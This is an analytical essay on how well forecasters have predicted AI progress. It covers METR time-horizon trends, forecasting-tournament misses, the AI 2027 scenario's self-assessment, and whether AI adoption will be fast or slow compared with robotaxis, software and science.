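A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to stay calibrated in these conditions. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast looked much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

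Measured against 27 hours, Cotra's original forecast has a log error of −0.12 and her revised forecast has one of at least +1.31. The comparison is rough because both forecasts were about tasks like the old ones, and the new tasks are harder. But the estimate that led her to revise had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for a fourfold increase. She also had other reasons, including AI agents that had written a web browser and other large programs.

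### Experts were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed them. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

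| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. All four errors are in the same direction, which is less likely to be bad luck than a single surprise would be. But better language models raised the AI scores on all four questions, so the errors are related and are weaker evidence than four independent misses.

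The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. General caution is therefore a poor explanation for the AI errors. A better one may be that the participants did not distinguish enough between technologies that were improving quickly and those that had barely started.

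Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

Participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was. The results therefore didn't show whose views on long-term risk to trust, though some readers had hoped they would.

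The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, which it announced in November 2025. It says the panel has 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and that it asks them for forecasts about once a month. Repeated surveys should show whether the experts correct their errors or, like the IEA with solar power, raise the starting point of each forecast but keep the same slope.

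Commentators inside the field have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for 2018 to 2025, each made only a year ahead. It counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

### AI 2027 grades itself

*AI 2027* is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Early in 2026, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that was predicted to take a year takes about a year and a half.

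| Prediction for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the group averaged the predictions. It sorted them by subject first, so that the seven forecasts about compute would not dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%. The grade for time horizons is even less settled. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's own model, but at 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained a mistake.

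This review is still much better than RethinkX's, because AI Futures Project includes the misses, discloses the mistake in its graph and uses the result to change its forecast. It had predicted the jump from programming to superhuman AI for 2027, but moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 once it allowed for slower growth in compute.

A flat projection from 2018, like the IEA's, implied about 700 gigawatts of new solar by 2025. The world added 2,300, which on the same scale is about 330% of the predicted pace. Like the IEA, the tournament's experts forecast too low. *AI 2027* forecast too high, as ARK Invest did on electric cars, but it missed by a smaller factor and over a much shorter period.

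That verdict may already be out of date. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz puts this pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

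The scenario's forecast for time horizons looks too fast. In a central version of its model, AI can complete three-week software tasks (about 120 working hours) 80% of the time by the end of 2026. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of only 5 to 7 hours. Harder tasks explain some of this roughly 20-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

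### Why the trends might carry over

The horizon trend has held through more than 15 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 27 hours. The price of solar modules halved only about eight times in falling from $100 a watt to 33 cents. Kwa and colleagues also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without their shortest tasks, was consistent with the models released since 2019.

METR applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and also found exponential growth, though at different levels. Forecasters had no such trend data for driving when they predicted that robotaxis would arrive in 2021.

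Most experts and superforecasters were also too cautious about progress on AI benchmarks, just as agencies and market researchers were about the growth of solar power. In both cases, extrapolating a simple trend did at least as well. Someone who dismisses a forecast of fast AI progress only because most experts find it extreme is relying on a rule that failed for solar installations.

These are good reasons to expect the measured quantities to keep rising for a year or two, but weaker reasons to expect AI that can do most people's work.

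### A benchmark has no dollars per watt

Solar costs are measured per watt, which is a fixed unit, but equal increases in task length do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They also note that an expert estimated 29% of the task times because METR had no valid human timing. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

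The unit also depends on whose time METR counts. Outside contractors working on METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced employee two to five hours.

Time horizons estimated from real work can be far shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's.

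The gap is so large that part of it probably comes from how the comparison was made. Naam had to convert scores on a general index into hours, and his critics point out that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. But he also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which a fixed share of impossible tasks doesn't easily explain.

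Tests by others gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. AI companies can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields.

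Reliability is another gap, and the one that delayed robotaxis. If METR's curve held at the extremes, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. This figure is a rough guide because METR has not measured 99% reliability, which would require many more short tasks.

### Tests run out

Unlike solar prices, which can keep falling, benchmark scores are capped at 100%, so log error in the score can understate misses near the top of the scale. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, and the actual score was 74.5%, a log error of only +0.13. For the share of problems left unsolved (15% forecast, 25.5% actual), the log error is −0.53.

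METR avoids a fixed ceiling by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks measure the same thing as short ones. One person has to debug a program in a single sitting, but a team can divide a year-long project into pieces. If AI agents can divide projects this way, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to divide the project well.

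The AI trend also has only one main source. Several organizations count solar installations, but nobody else times people on the same scale as METR, and forecasters rely heavily on its chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### Spending limits and self-improvement

Budgets and chip supply limit how fast training compute can grow. Suppose a company's largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, while a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. The cost of that run would rise almost threefold a year, from $500 million to $95 billion in five years. Solar power didn't face this problem to the same extent, because electricity sales paid for each panel. AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, so they may not reach the limit for some time, but the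 AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow.

Unlike solar panels, AI can do some of the research that improves it, so AI research might instead speed up without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. The second is less certain, because researchers also need compute for experiments, however many AI assistants they have.

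Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Faster progress can also have ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a recent jump at OpenAI happened because the company fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up the first stage of training for two years, and then caught up all at once.

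Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the projected horizon. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, and shows the horizon three years later, in November 2029.

| Each doubling takes | Doublings in three years | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 7 | 2 working years |
| The same time | 10 | 14 working years |
| 5% less | 13.5 | about 160 working years |
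| 10% less | no limit | no finite value |

The last row is a sign that the formula has broken down, since nothing grows without limit in three years. But seven years of data can't reliably distinguish between the first three rows. A similar change in the trend for solar costs would have taken decades to matter as much.

### Where does "transformative" begin?

Forecasters of electric cars expected buyers to switch when battery packs fell to $100 per kilowatt-hour. That threshold predicted sales poorly, but everyone could see when packs reached it. Forecasters have not agreed on a threshold for transformative AI on any of the three series. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as a milestone and extrapolated that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Other forecasters might choose a horizon of a year or a 40-year career.

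| Horizon | Year reached if it doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| One 40-year career | 2030 | 2033 |

Even if growth returned immediately to the old rate, horizons would reach a month around mid-2028, at the early end of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. The choice of milestone matters as much as the choice of trend. It moves the date by about three years at the fast rate and five at the slow one. Measuring horizons can't settle which milestone to use, because that depends on which tasks the economy needs done, how reliably, and how much of the work a computer can't check.

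## How fast does AI spread once it works?

An AI model that can do a month of skilled work has no effect on the economy until someone gives it that work. Adoption can be slow. In Phoenix, robotaxis still account for well under 1% of travel six years after they opened to the public. Researchers disagree about whether AI in general will spread as slowly, and about what self-driving cars are evidence of.

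### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when researchers invent it. Companies first have to turn a new method into products, and people have to adopt them.
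2. Where errors are costly, developers can't learn quickly from real use, because each trial can be only somewhat larger than the last one.
3. Elsewhere, organizations have to change how they work before they gain much. Much of what their staff know is not written down, so each organization has to learn separately.

Self-driving cars are their main evidence for the second premise. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. For the third premise, they cite electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

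Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument that AI will spread slowly would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

### The case for speed

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. It also argues that AI needs little integration, because people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without anyone having to build a new fleet of vehicles first.

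In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if AI were as capable as a human worker, companies should adopt it faster than they hire people. Companies hire all the time, although it is hard to tell who is good and new staff take months to learn the job. A company could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself, and the copy could read all the company's files in minutes. Patel concludes that AI was spreading slowly outside programming because it still lacked important abilities, especially learning on the job.

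The last argument is that AI can remove its own bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use AI to speed up their own research, then use the much more capable AI that results to overcome other obstacles, including bureaucracy. This argument has the least evidence because it relies on abilities that no AI has yet shown.

Running copies of an AI model is expensive, even though making them costs almost nothing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. AI needs data centres just as a robotaxi service needs vehicles, but the same chips can serve a programmer one minute and a lawyer the next.

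The two sides also read the history of self-driving differently. The AI Futures Project argues that the long delay must have come from how inefficiently AI learned, not from a limit that the world imposes, because some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects behave. The argument fits the early delays to robotaxis, which came mainly from software, but it doesn't explain why robotaxis spread so slowly in Phoenix after the software worked.

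### How many people use AI, and how much

AI adoption looks much faster when measured by users than by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, while chatbots are free to try. Most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

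Use was already much higher in some professions. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys measure whether people use AI, not how often, so a doctor who asks one question a month can count the same as one who asks twenty a day.

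The AI Futures Project prefers to measure AI's spread by what people will pay for it, because a tool can matter a lot even if people spend little time using it. By that measure, growth has been very fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

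Revenue also gives a way to check Patel's argument. He wrote that AI companies would earn trillions of dollars a year if their models matched human knowledge workers, whose wages add up to tens of trillions. Taking $30 trillion as a round figure for those wages:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue, yearly rate | Wages ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | about 13,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | about 920 |

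The gap for this one company shrank 14-fold in a year. Growth at that rate would close it in another two and a half years, which is a good reason to doubt that the rate will last that long. Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter. The money may also come from a narrow group of customers, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of Anthropic's large clients as a risk to the company.

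So the 2024 figures on work hours are now largely out of date. But AI revenue is only about a thousandth of knowledge workers' wages, so AI is still far from replacing them.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Programming is the best test of fast adoption, because code is easy to check, few rules restrict who may write it, and AI is unusually good at it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (September 2025 at the latest) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (March 2026).

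He did not say whose code he meant, so the score depends on which company's code is counted. The AI Futures Project gives the figure for Microsoft, and *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives the one for Snap, which owns Snapchat.

| Company | Share of code written by AI | Amodei's forecast for about that time | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mid-2025 | 30% | 90% | +1.10 |
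| Snap, April 2026 | 65% | nearly 100% | +0.43 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | over 90% | nearly 100% | under +0.11 |

If Amodei meant his own company, his 90% forecast was too early by at most a year, since Anthropic may have passed that level before September 2026. He was further off for Snap, where people still wrote 35% of new code a month after the date by which he thought they might be writing almost none. The companies may also count differently, and all three have reasons to want a high number.

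Even so, this forecast was much better than the carmakers' promises about 2021. It was wrong about the date by months or a year or two, but right that AI would soon write most of the code at some companies. The order in which companies reached that point also supports the AI Futures Project's expectation that AI developers would adopt their own tools first.

The share of code is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, AI's share would be about 98%. AI could therefore reach the 90% share without any engineer writing less code by hand.

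### Why programmers still have jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich, in which people decide what to build, execute the plan and deliver the result. AI speeds up the middle layer. The effect on the whole job is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the limit would be 2. The limit rises to 10 if AI can also speed up most of the deciding and delivering, so that s is 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't achieve that. Patel would answer that an AI able to learn on the job could do all three layers.

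Layoffs have so far been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Snap's chief executive gave AI as the main reason when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and many of the cuts were not in programming. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had done so because of AI they were already using.

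New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for cuts covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers may avoid ticking a box that invites bad publicity. A bigger problem is that companies can respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which no layoff notice records. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, citing research that found slower hiring rather than more departures. They have good evidence against the claim that AI had already caused mass layoffs by mid-2026, but it can't support the forecast in their title, which says "won't".

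### More ideas than scientists can test

AI has moved a bottleneck in science without removing it. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey in which 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the savings checking its output. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the true time savings could be smaller.

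A longer backlog of ideas can help. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a year and AI raises the number of ideas from 20 to 200, the scientists still run ten experiments, but they can choose better ideas to test. How much this speeds up discovery depends on how well they can predict which ideas will work.

Codreanu told Hall that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford University, said robots can so far run only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

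Scientists also use AI unevenly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. In a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

This evidence fits the view that the outside world limits how fast AI can have an effect. It counts less against the AI Futures Project, which expects the breakthrough to come from much more capable AI that might design better experiments or the robots to run them. But the survey shows that today's AI has not removed this limit, even for scientists who use it every day.

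### What carries over from robotaxis

Robotaxis spread slowly because errors can injure people, companies need permission to operate, the company is liable for what the car does, and nobody in the car can correct a mistake. Without someone to correct mistakes, a car that works 99% of the time is not good enough. Other uses of AI face only some of these obstacles.

| Use of AI | Can an error injure someone? | Who needs permission? | Who is mainly responsible? | Who can catch the error first? |
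|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Yes, within seconds | The operator | The operator | Nobody on board |
| Ordinary software | Rarely | Usually nobody | The company that releases it | Engineers and automatic tests |
| Draft of a legal document | No | The lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer |
| Doctor asking a chatbot | Yes | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor |
| Automatic hospital alert | Yes | Often the maker | The hospital and the maker | Staff, if they notice |
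| Proposed new drug | Yes | The drug company | The drug company | Laboratories and trials |
| Robot working in a home | Yes | Depends on the country | The maker or the owner | Often nobody |

The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to explain why high-stakes AI spreads slowly. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors meanwhile started asking ChatGPT about their patients, mostly without involving their hospitals.

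Both are right, because they describe different products. The chatbot could spread quickly because a licensed doctor still made the decision and took responsibility for it. Carmakers likewise sold driver-assistance systems for years while robotaxis were still in testing, because the driver was supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

AI therefore tends to spread quickly as an assistant but slowly as a replacement. Surveys of lawyers and doctors mostly measure its use as an assistant, so using them to predict when AI will do those jobs alone is much the same mistake as predicting robotaxis from sales of driver-assistance systems. People also don't catch all of AI's errors, and some lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot invented.

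The reliability problem also affects some software. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving work, described a nearly perfect ride he took in an early Waymo around 2014. Waymo could not offer the public a driverless service until years later. He expects a similar gap between demonstration and product wherever failures have serious consequences, including in parts of software engineering.

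The comparison with robotaxis is weakest for AI research itself. AI companies need no licence to let a model propose and run experiments on their computers. Most failed experiments waste only computing time, and a company can use a new model the day it is ready. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on this use of AI in research. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the "normal technology" framework might stop working after a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But he doubts that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to Mowshowitz, recursive self-improvement is now the core of Anthropic's business plan.

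### Forecasts to score later

RethinkX, ARK Invest and the banks have all published forecasts about AI and work since 2023. The table lists some of the best known.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| ARK, January 2023 | AI software earns up to $14 trillion in 2030 | In 2031, after agreeing what counts as AI software |
| ARK, January 2023 | The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls 70% a year until 2030 | Yes, every year |
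| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Generative AI raises world output by 7% over ten years | No, because the start date is unclear |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | AI exposes the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation | No, because "exposes" has no date or outcome |
| Goldman Sachs, February 2024 | Companies ship 1.4 million humanoid robots in 2035, in a market worth $38 billion | In 2036 |
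| RethinkX, 2024 | An hour of humanoid robot labour costs under $10 at launch, under $1 before 2035 and under 10 cents before 2045 | In 2035 and 2045, if robots do comparable work |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | More than a billion humanoid robots are in use by 2050 | In 2051 |

None of these comes with a probability, so nobody will be able to give them a Brier score.

Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years is hard to score for the same reason as RethinkX's robotaxi forecast. The ten years start only once adoption is widespread, so a defender can always say that it isn't widespread enough yet. Even with an agreed start date, a scorer would have to estimate how large the economy would have been without AI. The figure of 300 million jobs is an estimate of how much work AI might be able to do, so it could be correct even if nobody lost a job.

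ARK's $14 trillion is 430 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had to earn it all, its revenue would need to double about every six months until 2030. It has recently doubled about every three months, and other companies' revenue counts too, so the forecast could still come true, unlike ARK's robotaxi forecast. But ARK's forecasts of electric car sales failed because it expected fast early growth to continue in a much larger market. Because ARK wrote "up to", it will also be able to claim that a far lower figure was consistent with its forecast.

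RethinkX's forecast put a price on robot labour before companies were selling much of it, as did its estimate of 16 cents for a robotaxi mile. Goldman Sachs's figures for 2035 imply a price of about $27,000 per robot. A robot bought at that price would have to work for 27,000 hours to bring its purchase cost down to $1 an hour, not counting electricity and repairs. That is just over three years without a break, or about thirteen years of 40-hour weeks. RethinkX's robotaxi estimate also assumed heavier use than Waymo's cars have had. Anyone scoring the robot forecast in 2035 will need to know what robots cost, how many hours they work and how much they get done in an hour.

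One side of the wider dispute has made a more testable forecast than the other. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, or by 2035 at the latest. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, and their forecast of change over "decades" can't be confirmed before the 2040s, although a sudden jump in productivity across many industries could prove it wrong much sooner.
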